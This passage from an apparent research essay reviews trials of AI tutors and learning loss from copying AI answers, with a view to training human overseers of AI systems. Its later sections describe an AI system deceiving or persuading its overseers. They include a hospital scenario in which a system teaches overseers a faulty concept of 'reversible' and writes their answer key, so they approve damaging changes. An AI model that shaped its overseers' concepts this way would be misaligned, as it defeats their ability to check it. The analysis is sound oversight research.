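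This result is weaker than it looks, because the researchers examined several outcomes and this was one of the most favourable. But they had a good reason to focus on the first exercise, since nearly all students reached it and many did not reach the second. Scores on the topic students had not practised were also almost the same with and without AI, as one would expect if the tutor had taught something specific. Because both groups had a single class period, a true gain of 3 points would mean slightly faster learning. For comparison, students with neither AI nor the mastery rule scored only 4.3 points higher on the first exercise they had practised than on its counterpart from the other topic.

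Without AI, the mastery rule raised the share of students who got three answers in a row right on the first exercise by 29 percentage points, but these students did no better a week later. Some may have reached the target through luck or repeated attempts at similar problems. A training course for overseers that certifies people after a short run of correct answers could likewise certify some who haven't learned the material.

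### Choosing the next problem

*Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of an AI tutor in a Python course that ran for about five months at ten high schools in Taipei. All students had the same lessons and the same chatbot, which avoided giving answers until a student had made an effort. An algorithm chose the practice problems for a randomly selected half of the students, while the other half worked through a fixed sequence from easy to hard.

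The algorithm keeps a range of guesses about how well a student can already solve the problems in a module, how good they could become with practice, and how quickly they learn. After each problem, a language model estimates how many serious attempts the student made and how productive their conversation with the chatbot was. The algorithm gives more weight to the guesses that fit this evidence. It then simulates many sequences of problems at four levels of difficulty, finds the one with the best predicted result, and gives the student the first problem in it. After the student solves that problem, the algorithm repeats the process.

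Among the 770 students in the analysis, those with the personalized sequence scored 0.15 SD higher on a written exam taken without digital devices. A typical student in the personalized group would score higher than about 56% of the other group. Because everyone had a chatbot, the trial shows the value of choosing problems well, not of the chatbot.

Chung and colleagues describe the gain as equivalent to six to nine months of schooling by some estimates, which is surprising for a five-month course. The conversion draws on *Equivalent Years of Schooling* (Evans and Yuan, 2019), which estimated that students in a group of low- and middle-income countries gain 0.15 to 0.21 SD in literacy per school year. The estimate came from comparing how well adults with different amounts of schooling could read, according to a World Bank blog post. Chung and colleagues chose a faster rate of 0.20 to 0.30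 SD a year, typical of countries such as the United States and Finland. At that rate, a gain of 0.15 SD takes half to three quarters of a school year.

The arithmetic is right, but a year of schooling is a poor unit for measuring gains in Python. Adults improve slowly in general reading, whereas beginners in a new subject can improve by a large fraction of an SD in weeks. If the ordinary course raised Python scores by 1 SD in five months, an extra 0.15 SD would equal 15% of the course's gain, or about three weeks of instruction. The schooling conversion would equate the whole course with three to five years of school. Angel Chung, the lead author, told The Hechinger Report that the conversion was "not a perfect estimate".

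The personalized group also practised for longer, about an hour per module compared with half an hour or less for the others, according to The Hechinger Report. Over ten modules, that is at least five extra hours. Both groups completed about the same number of problems, and Chung and colleagues attribute nearly all of the gain to greater engagement, measured by time and attempts. The algorithm seems to have made students willing to work harder, which is valuable, but the trial is not evidence that they learned more per hour.

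### What the more successful tutors had in common

Few of these trials tested a single feature of a tutor, so explanations of why the tutors worked are partly guesswork. One common feature is good material prepared by people. The Harvard tutor had Kestin's feedback notes. LearnLM had the text of each question, the student's wrong answer and an explanation of the misconception behind it. Nobody could write such explanations for a machine-unique concept until the first groups of learners had shown which mistakes people make when they try to learn it.

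Another principle is that students try a problem before they get the answer. The tutors in Harvard, Taiwan and Tennessee all followed it, and unrestricted chatbots have sometimes lowered students' later unaided scores. But withholding answers doesn't guarantee success, since Khanmigo did that too. The NUMI results suggest that students also need a reason to work through their mistakes, because the AI tutor showed signs of helping only when students had to give several correct answers before moving on.

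Time spent on useful practice also seems to matter. In the math part of the GRE trial, people whose AI tutors replied faster sent more messages, those who sent more messages solved more practice problems, and those who solved more problems improved more. These are correlations, and people who find the material easy may both practice more and improve more. But extra practice could explain why some models whose lesson plans expert tutors ranked low still produced gains as large as human tutors did.

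Organizations should therefore be careful about choosing a tutor based on how good its lessons look. Adak and colleagues examined 88 studies of tutors built on language models and found that 77 evaluated teaching quality, while only 34 measured learner or task outcomes. Evidence was especially scarce on whether people could apply what they learned to new problems or remember it later. An overseer needs to do both, since the next case will differ from the lesson and may arrive months after it.

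Elaborate structure may be less important for adults with a reason to learn. Northcutt and colleagues gave their AI tutors only two short sets of instructions, and the AI tutors matched human tutors over one hour of tutoring. The participants were adults in a paid study, while the Tennessee students were children who had fallen behind in a subject and had to attend the sessions. Overseers who need a concept for their work are probably more like the paid adults, though few would have a tutor for only an hour.

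### Novices, experts and the Digital Tutor

Most of these trials taught beginners, and there are signs that experienced people gain less. In Taiwan, the personalized sequence raised the scores of Python beginners by 0.215 SD but those of students with some experience by only 0.008 SD. The reported p-value implies a margin of error of about 0.2 SD around the second figure, so experienced students could have gained a similar amount. They would plausibly gain less from a course that covers much they already know, but this may not apply to experts learning a concept that is new to them in a field they know.

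Medical trials come closer to professional training but also rely on beginners, so they don't show how much a practising surgeon would learn. *Artificial intelligence augmented tutoring vs expert instruction*, a review of surgical training, combined four studies with 268 participants. AI tutoring raised experts' ratings of technical skill by 0.20 points more than teaching by human experts did (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.39), but the reviewers had low certainty in the result. Learners with AI also reported more distracting mental effort. *Real-Time Intelligent Coaching Versus Human Expert Instruction in Surgical Skills Training* reviewed three randomized trials with 281 participants, all medical students with no surgical experience. One trial found no significant difference between the AI tutor and a human tutor, and another found better performance with AI.

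The strongest evidence that software can greatly speed up how adults gain expertise predates language models. DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded a Digital Tutor to train Navy information technology technicians. J. D. Fletcher and John Morrison evaluated it for the Institute for Defense Analyses, which advises the US government. After 16 weeks of full-time training, the tutor's graduates did better on a written test and at diagnosing network faults than graduates of a 35-week classroom course. They also did better than technicians who had worked in the fleet for an average of about nine years.

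Digital Tutor graduates surpassed the standard of the classroom graduates in 16 weeks instead of 35, less than half the time. This is a much larger acceleration than any in the trials of language models. But the comparison involved only about a dozen people per group, and nobody can randomly assign people to nine years of experience. The experienced technicians may also have spent those years on a narrower range of equipment than the test covered. The result does not mean that the tutor compressed nine years of learning into four months, because the technicians had spent those years working, not studying full-time.

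The Digital Tutor also gave people far more teaching. Its sixteen weeks of full-time study came to around 600 hours, compared with one hour in the GRE trial and about 11 hours in the second year of the Khanmigo trial. Nobody in these trials received close to 600 hours of tutoring from a language model, so the small effects of AI tutors in schools do not rule out large gains from intensive professional training.

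The Digital Tutor's designers modelled it on human experts teaching students one to one. They could do this because the experts already understood computer networks, knew which faults to set as exercises and could tell whether a student had fixed them. In the language-model trials, too, the teachers and exam writers already knew the mathematics, physics and Python that students had to learn. No human expert can yet teach a machine-unique concept for a designer to copy, so the four grandmasters had to work from AlphaZero's example moves.

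## When AI help goes unused or reduces learning

Giving overseers an AI tutor doesn't guarantee that they will learn from it. They may let the AI do the work that would have taught them something, drop other study that was helping them, or hardly open the tutor at all. A teacher can detect each of these problems, but only by checking more than how well people do with the AI's help.

### Doing the learner's work

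Bastani, Bastani and colleagues tested two chatbots in mathematics classes at a Turkish high school in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, which PNAS published in 2025 as *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. Nearly 1,000 students in about 50 classes took part in four 90-minute sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, and students practised on set problems and then took an exam without books or laptops. Every exam problem closely resembled a practice problem. The researchers randomly assigned classes to practise with only textbooks and notes, or with one of the chatbots as well.

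Both chatbots used OpenAI's GPT-4. The plain one had the text of the problem and instructions to tutor the student and do what the student asked. The guarded one had instructions to ask for the student's own work first, give as little help as possible and never reveal the full solution. It also had the correct answer and teachers' notes on likely mistakes. For a problem about parallel lines, for instance, teachers noted that students might think the slope of 2x − 3y + 5 = 0 is 2 instead of 2/3.

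| Help during practice | Practice score (out of 100) | Unaided exam score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes only | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Plain chatbot | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| Guarded chatbot | 64.5 | 31.7 |

Compared with having only a textbook, the plain chatbot raised students' practice scores by 48% but lowered their exam scores by 17%, or about 0.19 SD. The guarded chatbot raised practice scores by 127% but made no clear difference to exam scores.

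Bastani and colleagues conclude that students were copying answers from the plain chatbot, which was often wrong. When the researchers sent it the students' most common message, "What is the answer?", it answered correctly only 51% of the time. If its faulty reasoning had misled students, they should have done worse on the matching exam problems, but the researchers found no clear sign of this. Arithmetic errors also lowered practice scores about as much as faulty reasoning did, although students who were following the working should have caught more of the arithmetic errors.

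Today's models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics, and the study's estimates give a rough idea of how much that would matter. For problems that the plain chatbot always got right, the estimated loss on the exam was 3.5 points, compared with 5.4 overall. This suggests that about two thirds of the harm would remain with a chatbot that never made a mistake, though the margin of error on the 3.5 points is wide enough to include no harm.

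Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, studied much longer use, following 26,811 secondary school students in a Chinese county for 30 months as the share using generative AI rose from almost none to about 80%. Students chose their own tools and later reported when they had started. The researchers compared the change in each user's scores after that date with the change over the same months among students who never used AI. Within about six months, users' homework scores rose by 18% and their time per assignment fell from 64 to 45 minutes, but their scores on monthly closed-book exams fell by 20%, a drop the researchers call a learning penalty.

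Entrance exam scores fell more slowly. Among students who had used AI for at least two years, scores were 18% lower on college entrance exams and 24% lower on high school entrance exams. The average loss across all users was only about 7%, because many had started recently.

This was not a randomized trial, so something else may have changed when students started using AI. The World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital* suggests that some may have started after their parents moved away for work, which itself tends to lower achievement. Strömberg and colleagues think such shocks explain little, because only five students who weren't using AI had a comparable fall in scores over six months. Students whose marks had dropped may also have misremembered starting at about that time, which would make the two events look more closely linked than they were.

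Strömberg and colleagues point out that the 20% loss they found in China is close to the 17% loss in Turkey, but in standard deviations the Chinese loss was much larger, at 1.4 SD compared with 0.19 SD. Part of the difference arises because the Chinese figure uses averages across seven to nine subjects, which vary less between students than marks in one subject. Measured against single-subject marks, the Chinese loss is about 0.7 SD, still more than three times the Turkish one. Months of copying could well do more harm than four sessions, but the evidence that AI lowered scores is stronger than the evidence for the size of the loss.

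Adults at work can have the same problem. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) describe an experiment they ran through a fellowship programme at Anthropic. They asked 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a software library for running several operations at once, to complete two tasks with it. Half of them, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone was told to finish as fast as possible, with a limit of 35 minutes, and then took a quiz without AI.

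Programmers with the AI assistant scored 4.15 points (0.74 SD) lower on the 27-point quiz than those without it. (Shen and Tamkin call this 17%, though 4.15 out of 27 is nearer 15%.) They were not significantly faster on average. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill closest to oversight. Programmers without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, and Shen and Tamkin think this is why they learned more.

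The researchers watched screen recordings and sorted 24 of the 26 people in the AI group by how they had used the assistant:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
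| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The 12 people who relied on the assistant to write or fix their code averaged about 33% on the quiz. The 12 who used it to understand the code averaged about 69%, roughly the same as people without AI. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so those who used it to understand the code may have been people who would have learned more anyway. However, *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) found that access to a general-purpose chatbot raised undergraduates' unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations.

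A teacher can spot copying by comparing assisted work with unaided tests. If practice scores rise, or the work takes much less time, while unaided scores stay flat or fall, the AI is probably doing the work. Strömberg and colleagues looked for students who earned high homework marks in less time than the fastest students without AI. About 81% of AI users fit this pattern, and they accounted for most of the learning penalty. Users who spent as long on homework as non-users had similar exam scores to them. A teacher can also check the students' messages to the AI, since those who wanted to copy mostly just asked for the answer.

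### Displacing other study

People can also learn less if they use an AI tutor instead of joining discussions, taking quizzes or asking a teacher questions. Liu, Sweet and colleagues looked for this effect at the University of Maryland in autumn 2025, in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*. The university's provost had asked for a study before offering an AI assistant to all 40,000 students, according to Barshay's *Same researcher, opposite results* (2026). The researchers randomly chose 15 of 30 instructors to add the assistant to their course websites. It ran on GPT-4o and drew on course materials the instructors selected. The study included 2,379 students.

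In comparisons between sections of the same course, students with access to the assistant had final grades 0.37 SD lower than students without it. Across all courses, including pairs that were only similar, the difference was 0.29 SD (p between 0.05 and 0.10). Students with access participated 0.90 SD less in online activities, such as discussions, quizzes and assignments, in the same-course comparison, and they were active on the course site on fewer days. Students who used the assistant were more likely than classmates who didn't to report asking their instructors fewer questions.

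Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, argues that these effects are too large to believe. Only about 15% of students with access used the assistant, and about 40% of those used it for only one session. It gave direct answers by default, and by the end of term only two instructors had it set to guide students instead. Liu and colleagues found that about 74% of requests were for information, explanations or solutions, and 0.7% were for feedback on the student's own work. The trial therefore provides little evidence about tutoring.

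A simple calculation supports Bartanen's objection. About 15% of students used the assistant. If it affected only them, an average loss of 0.29 SD across everyone would require a loss of about 1.9 SD (0.29 / 0.15) among users. That would move a student from the middle of the class to the bottom 3%, yet many of these users had opened the assistant once. Participation fell by about 0.90 SD, with similar drops in the full sample and the same-course comparison, so users' participation would have had to fall by about 6 SD (0.90 / 0.15), which is practically impossible.

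If the effects are real, most of them must have come about in some other way. Instructors who had the assistant may have set fewer online activities, or students may have seen it as permission to use other chatbots. Liu and colleagues say readers should consider the wider use of AI at the university.

Chance is also a serious possibility, because the researchers randomized 30 instructors, not 2,379 students. A few strict markers in one group could lower its average grades. Suppose instructors' average grades typically differ by 0.5 SD for reasons unrelated to AI. The difference between two groups of 15 instructors would then have a standard error of 0.5 × √(2/15), or 0.18 SD, and a gap of at least 0.29 SD in either direction would arise by chance about 11% of the time. Matching instructors by course reduces this problem, but two people can teach and mark the same course very differently.

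The grade result is therefore weak evidence that the assistant reduced learning. The abstract of the October 2026 working paper, *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, included only the larger grade effect and suggested that an AI tutor may "displace" other activities. The later version adds the 0.29 SD figure and replaces "displace" with "reduce", which is closer to what the evidence supports. The fall in participation is larger, but it also depends on how instructors use their course sites.

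A tutor could still plausibly displace other learning activities, and a teacher can watch for this by recording what learners do outside the tutor. Warning signs include fewer practice quizzes, contributions to discussions, and questions to colleagues or instructors. The teacher also needs a comparison group that doesn't use the tutor, because participation can drop for many other reasons, such as a busy term. If participation falls just as much in that group, the tutor is probably not the cause.

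### Going unused

Many learners who are given an AI tutor never use it. *Access is Not Enough* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, 2026) reports two trials of an AI reading tutor with 355 American elementary school children, one in after-school programmes and the other during the school day. The children were supposed to have at least two 30-minute sessions a week for 14 to 31 weeks, depending on the site. Among children assigned to work alone, 39% in the first trial and 47% in the second never used the tutor.

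Children working alone averaged only 2 minutes a week in the first trial and 5 in the second, including those who never used the tutor. The company that provides the tutor says children typically need at least 30 minutes a week to benefit. Most of the shortfall in the second trial came from missed weeks. Children averaged about 26 minutes in the weeks they used the tutor, but there were only four or five such weeks on average.

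The researchers randomly assigned other children to work in small groups with a helper who encouraged them but didn't teach reading. The helpers were programme staff in the after-school trial and middle school students in the other. Sessions began with about 10 minutes of conversation and ended with a few minutes of reflection, which left only about 15 minutes for the tutor. Even so, children with a helper used the tutor for 1 minute more per week in the first trial and read 71% more stories. In the second trial, they used it for 4.4 minutes more per week and read 80% more stories.

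Their reading scores did not improve. This is unsurprising, because the helpers added only about 22 minutes of use over the whole first trial and 98 minutes over the second. If children gained as much per hour from the reading tutor as Tennessee students did from practice with Khanmigo, 98 minutes would raise their scores by about 0.01 SD, far too little to detect with 181 children. The trials show that encouragement can increase use, but not whether the tutor works for children who use it as intended. Both groups also had the tutor, so the trials did not compare AI tutoring with ordinary lessons.

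Students who try an AI tutor may still not use it well. In the Khanmigo trial, Oreopoulos and Low found that 96% of students tried the tutor at least once, but the median student messaged it on only a third of practice days and in 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were just answers or clicks on suggested prompts.

Barshay reports a rule of thumb that only about 5% of students use educational software as much as its makers recommend. Goblins, an AI math tutor used in Arizona, did better on one measure. Half of about 6,000 students solved at least two problems a week, perhaps partly because teachers chose and assigned the problems. But only 6% used it for at least half an hour a week.

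Tracking each learner's time on the tutor week by week can show whether the help is going unused. Counting accounts would have made Khanmigo look almost universally popular, and a weekly average would have hidden whether learners had short sessions or missed them. Missed sessions call for protected time and someone to check attendance, while learners who attend but never ask for help may need tasks that require it.

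### Why assisted performance and confidence mislead

Organizations can easily measure how well people work with AI, but this may be a poor measure of what those people have learned. Suppose an overseer accepts an AI system's answer in 90% of cases and judges the other 10% alone. The AI is right 95% of the time, and the overseer's own judgment is right 40% of the time. Together they get 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 40 = 89.5% of cases right. If training raises the overseer's own accuracy by 20 percentage points, to 60%, their combined accuracy rises by only 2 points, to 91.5%. A loss of skill would be just as hard to see in the combined figure.

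*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes the same problem at a larger scale. Companies and researchers have plenty of data on how people use existing skills with AI, but little on whether they are forming new ones. Controlled experiments can measure learning, but not across a whole workforce. An organization could see its overseers clearing more cases every month and not notice that newcomers were failing to learn the concepts they need.

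Testers also need to check that people follow the rules on AI use. In two early pilots of the programmer experiment, 25% to 35% of participants used AI when they were not supposed to, some of them during the quiz. This happened in the second pilot despite explicit warnings. Shen and Tamkin switched to another recruitment platform and used screen recordings to confirm that people were following the rules. Overseers whose jobs depend on passing a test may also use AI even if they are asked not to.

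Students can misjudge how much they have learned with AI, so their own impressions are a poor substitute for a test. In Turkey, students with the plain chatbot did worse on the exam but did not think they had done worse or learned less. Students with the guarded chatbot thought they had done significantly better, although they had not. Zhang (2026), in *Using AI could reduce exam scores by a fifth*, reports that the Chinese study's researchers also warned that AI can create a "deceptive sense of fluency" by making tasks feel effortless. Learners can easily follow an explanation they could not have produced themselves, and they won't discover this unless they have to try.

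The programmers judged their own learning more accurately. Those with AI found the tasks easier but correctly reported learning less than those without it. They may have been better judges because they were experienced adults, or because some knew they had pasted in code without reading it. Such self-ratings can warn of a problem, but they can't show that someone has learned a concept.

### What carries over to expert overseers

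Even experienced people may learn less with AI help when the concept is new to them. More than half of the programmers had at least seven years of coding experience, although Anthropic's summary calls them mostly junior. People given AI scored lower on average at every level of experience, but the groups were small because the study had only 52 people. An experienced programmer was still a beginner with Trio, just as a senior radiologist would be a beginner with a feature that only a model had used before.

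*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) gives a more hopeful picture of elite learners. It followed 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025 and looked in their practice records for a pattern associated with AI use. A stronger pattern went with slower growth in skill among ordinary users, but not among those linked to the top student programming contests. However, contestants have to qualify without AI, so the contests may have excluded people whose skills had suffered, and the result does not show that an expert can safely copy answers.

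People need a reason to learn, but overseers usually have a case to finish, a deadline and an AI system that can finish the case for them. Their situation is much like that of the programmers, who were paid a flat fee and told to be quick. An organization could reduce the temptation to copy the AI's answers by setting aside separate time for training and by hiding the AI's verdict until overseers have recorded their own. It could also let them practice on old cases, where they can make and correct mistakes without doing harm. Training this way takes longer than reading the AI's answers, but saving that time is of little use if overseers do not learn the concept.

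Low use should be easier to fix among professionals than among young children, because an employer can pay for the hours and require attendance. But adults also ignore optional tools, as the Maryland students did, and busy experts may too. The paid participants in the GRE trial each had a scheduled hour with their tutor, so their results do not show how often busy overseers would choose to use one.

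## How AI teachers can shape the concepts people hold

Overseers who learn from an AI tutor acquire concepts that the tutor helped to choose and define. The tutor can teach some concepts and leave out others, and it can name and describe a concept in a way that steers people towards one understanding of it. If it teaches thousands of people, they may all end up sorting cases the same way. It can also mislead people deliberately, either because someone has told it to or because the model has aims of its own.

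Researchers have found evidence of all four kinds of influence, but mostly by measuring people's opinions, their choice of words or their moves in a game. People's opinions and words can change while their concepts stay the same. Someone can change their mind about the death penalty without changing what they mean by "punishment", or start saying "mug" instead of "cup" for the same objects. To show that a concept has changed, researchers would need to show that people sort cases differently, including new cases they judge without the AI.

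### Choosing what to teach

The grandmasters in the AlphaZero study saw only concepts that another program could learn from a small set of examples. A course for overseers would probably need a similar filter to exclude lessons that nobody could follow. But a system's riskiest decisions may depend on concepts that the filter removes, and overseers who mastered the course could then wrongly believe they knew everything that mattered.

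A tutor that adapts to each learner also chooses what to teach during the lesson. Kim and colleagues warn that a model's picture of its user can affect its behaviour in subtle and undesired ways. For example, a tutor that wrongly judged an overseer to be weak at statistics might never mention false alarm rates. The overseer would have no way to notice the gap, since everything the tutor taught could be accurate.

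Studies of writing assistants show how this kind of influence might work. In *Reactive Writers* (2026), participants wrote with an assistant whose suggestions favoured one side of an issue. They accepted only ideas they agreed with, but they could only judge the ideas the assistant showed them. *Reactive Writers* compares this to agenda-setting, in which news organizations influence which topics the public considers important. Its findings are not strictly causal, but two large experiments have shown that biased suggestions can shift attitudes.

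The experiments in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* involved 2,582 people. Participants who wrote with a biased autocomplete tool later expressed attitudes closer to the tool's position. The topics included standardized testing, the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Warning people beforehand or debriefing them afterwards did not reduce the shift. The suggestions supplied arguments and wording as well as topics, so the experiments do not show how much of the shift came from the choice of topics alone.

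### Names and framing

When an AI tutor teaches a concept that only machines have, its name for the concept may be the only one people know, and the name's associations may affect where they apply it. Suppose a chess tutor teaches a plan in which players hold back an attack while improving the positions of their other pieces. Players who learn it as "patient defence" may look for it in different positions from players who learn it as "delayed attack", even if both groups studied the same examples.

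People pick up words from AI. Early versions of ChatGPT used "delve" far more often than people did. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) looked for such words in unscripted conversation, where speakers can't paste in a chatbot's text. Their updated analysis covers 824,634 podcast episodes up to April 2026. They estimated how often people would have said "delve" without ChatGPT by using a mix of other words that had followed the same trend before ChatGPT's release.

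In science and technology podcasts, use of "delve" rose to about 44% above this estimate 13 to 18 months after the release (95% confidence interval 22% to 63%). It later fell to 15% below the estimate. Yakura and colleagues suggest that people began to avoid the word once it became known as a sign of AI writing, and that newer models also used it less.

The effect varies a lot between words. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (Anderson, Galpin and Juzek, 2025) compared podcasts from before and after 2022, using about 11 million words from each period. Of 20 words that chatbots favour, 14 became more common and 6 less common. Use of "surpass" more than doubled, while use of "crucial" fell by about a quarter. Overall use of the 20 words rose significantly, but use of their synonyms did not. Anderson and colleagues leave open whether AI caused the change.

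Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment, which gives better evidence of cause. In it, 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms for various things, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, the players described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%. Because the researchers assigned the words at random, the chatbot must have caused the difference. Only 15 people noticed anything odd about its vocabulary.

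The experiment shows that people can adopt a teacher's vocabulary without noticing, though the players' concepts may not have changed. This would matter more if the new word meant something slightly different from the old one. An overseer who starts to say "contained" instead of "reversible" may also start to approve different plans. The experiment did not test for this.

### Many learners, one scheme

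The best evidence that people can converge on an AI's way of doing things comes from professional Go. *The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang et al., 2025) studied the patterns that professionals played in the first eight alternating moves in a corner, from 2003 to 2021. Before a strong program became publicly available in February 2017, the four most common patterns made up 8–13% of those played each year. Their share then rose to as much as 37%. One pattern that players had almost never used before soon accounted for 18.7%.

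Choi and colleagues also calculated the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which economists use to measure market concentration, by squaring each pattern's share and adding up the results. If players used N patterns equally often, the index would be 1/N. It rose from about 0.005 to 0.05, equivalent to going from 200 equally common patterns to 20.

The best players converged the most. By 2021, ten patterns made up 66.8% of the patterns played by the top tenth of professionals, compared with 52.6% for the bottom tenth. Choi and colleagues think this is because Go programs don't explain their choices, so it takes great skill to learn from them. If so, expertise may not protect overseers from convergence, because the people best able to learn from an AI may also move closest to its way of thinking.

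The study had no comparison group, but the patterns had been stable for many years before 2017, so AI is the most likely cause of the sudden change. Players also seem to have had a good reason to change, because a corner pattern is supposed to leave both sides with equal chances, and the new patterns come closer to this than the old ones did. However, a Go program estimated those chances, so players are partly judging the lesson by the teacher's own standard. This is a minor problem in Go, where the programs' wins against everyone show that their estimates are good. It is a bigger problem when an AI system proposes a plan nobody has tried, because there is no such record to check.

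Professionals use fewer opening patterns, but Go as a whole does not seem to have become simpler. Shin and colleagues (2023) found more novel moves, and Cerioli and colleagues found more complicated positions, though a move that is new to the history of Go can also be the one most professionals now play. According to Choi and colleagues, professionals also spend less time on the standard patterns and more on later stages of the game, where preparation with a program helps less. AI can therefore increase what people know while making their knowledge more alike.

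Convergence is worse for oversight than for Go, because an organization that uses several overseers wants them to make different mistakes. Suppose each of three overseers misses a certain kind of flaw 20% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss it 0.8% of the time (0.2³). If they miss it because they all learned the same faulty concept from the same tutor, all three may miss it nearly 20% of the time, and the second and third overseers would add little protection.

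### Deliberate misdirection

AI models can now persuade people better than human experts can. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with professional canvassers and world championship debaters, among others, in 18,978 conversations. The AI was more persuasive even when the experts chose their issues and did research in advance. Its advantage seems to come from supplying more information faster. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, coached experts could match it. A good tutor also supplies relevant information quickly, so the same ability can help people learn or mislead them.

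In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued either for or against it. The models could substantially raise or lower belief, and the researchers found no consistent advantage for the truth. Participants rated the model that promoted the conspiracy as more informative and collaborative than the one that argued against it. Organizations therefore shouldn't rely on overseers' ratings to find out whether a tutor is misleading those overseers.

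In the same experiments, correcting people afterwards reversed the effect, and telling the model to give only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting conspiracies. One model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote them. But correction requires someone who knows the truth, and such a person may be hard to find when a concept is new. An instruction to be accurate works only if the model follows it, and a model with deceptive aims might not.

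*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that between 36% and 42% of the immediate persuasive effect of talking with a model on people's political opinions remained a month later.

Covert influence in everyday use appears to be much weaker. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first had a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up, the second had an ordinary chatbot, and the third had an ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 SD, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36 SD. These effects were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a question with two possible answers.

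Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force anyone into a persuasive conversation. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026), an essay on the website LessWrong, likewise argues that the strong effects found in studies have not appeared in the real world. But an employer can require overseers to attend lessons. A course on a system's concepts would also involve hours of open conversation about one subject with an attentive learner, so it would resemble the single conversation much more than the eight weeks of occasional remarks. The small covert effect is therefore less reassuring for training than for everyday use.

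An AI tutor's unintended biases may matter less than deliberate persuasion when learners already have views on the subject. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), models told to argue for one side shifted people's positions, but models that only provided information had no detectable effect. This finding may not apply to new concepts. Most people have political views that they can compare with what a chatbot tells them. A learner who meets a machine-unique concept has nothing to compare it with, so even an unintended bias could become part of the concept.

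### Measuring a change in a concept

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* comes closer to measuring concepts, because it studied where people draw the line between two categories. Participants looked at sets of 12 faces and judged whether each set was more sad or more happy overall. Their slight initial bias disappeared with practice. They then judged 300 more sets, and after each judgment they saw a biased AI's answer and could change their own. They changed it in about 33% of the cases where the AI disagreed with them and in 0.3% of the cases where it agreed. The researchers found that working with the AI made people's judgments more biased.

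A shift in where people draw the line between sad and happy is closer to a change of concept than a new opinion about the death penalty is. But people may have kept the same idea of sadness and learned to answer "sad" more readily when unsure. They had also held this concept since childhood. To find out how a tutor shapes a new concept, researchers could teach the same one to two groups with slightly different examples or names, then have both groups sort unfamiliar cases without AI. If the groups disagreed mainly on borderline cases, and still did weeks later, the tutor would have shaped the concept itself.

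### Judging a system by concepts it taught

An AI teacher's influence is most dangerous when the teacher is also the system people are supposed to check. An overseer who accurately learns a faulty concept from the system will make the same mistakes it does and see nothing wrong. More effective teaching therefore makes the overseer less likely to notice the fault.

A faulty concept can be especially hard to notice if it keeps a familiar name. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) point out that if people are given whatever new picture of the world helps them make the best predictions, that picture might discard familiar concepts such as "robber", or keep them but change what they mean. They consider a changed meaning as bad as losing the concept, or worse if people don't notice the change.

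Suppose an AI system maintains a hospital's computers, and its overseers approve only reversible changes. The system proposes 200 changes, of which 20 can't be undone. Twelve of those 20 would cause problems that show up on a monitoring dashboard. The other eight would damage only the backup copies of patient records, which the dashboard doesn't cover. The system learned from dashboard data, so it treats a change as reversible if the dashboard would return to normal after someone tried to undo it.

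The system teaches the overseers this concept with many examples, all labeled correctly by the system's own standard. They get full marks on the final test because the system also supplied the answer key. They then reject the 12 changes that would show up on the dashboard and approve the other 188, including the eight that would damage the backups.

The system has not lied, and the overseers have learned exactly what it taught. The hospital may even take their perfect agreement with the system as a sign that oversight is working. Before the course, the overseers would have asked whether the hospital could restore everything, which might have led them to the backups. Now they think they have already asked that question, because the system used the familiar word.

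### Human teachers shape concepts too

All teaching shapes concepts, and people got many of their concepts from others before AI arrived. A medical school decides which features of a scan its students learn to see, and a student who learned no one else's concepts would see very little. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) examines more than 118,000 Go games from over four centuries and finds distinct eras in how professionals opened the game, reflecting changes in how skilled players shared information. Go players were thus shaping one another's play long before they could learn from computers.

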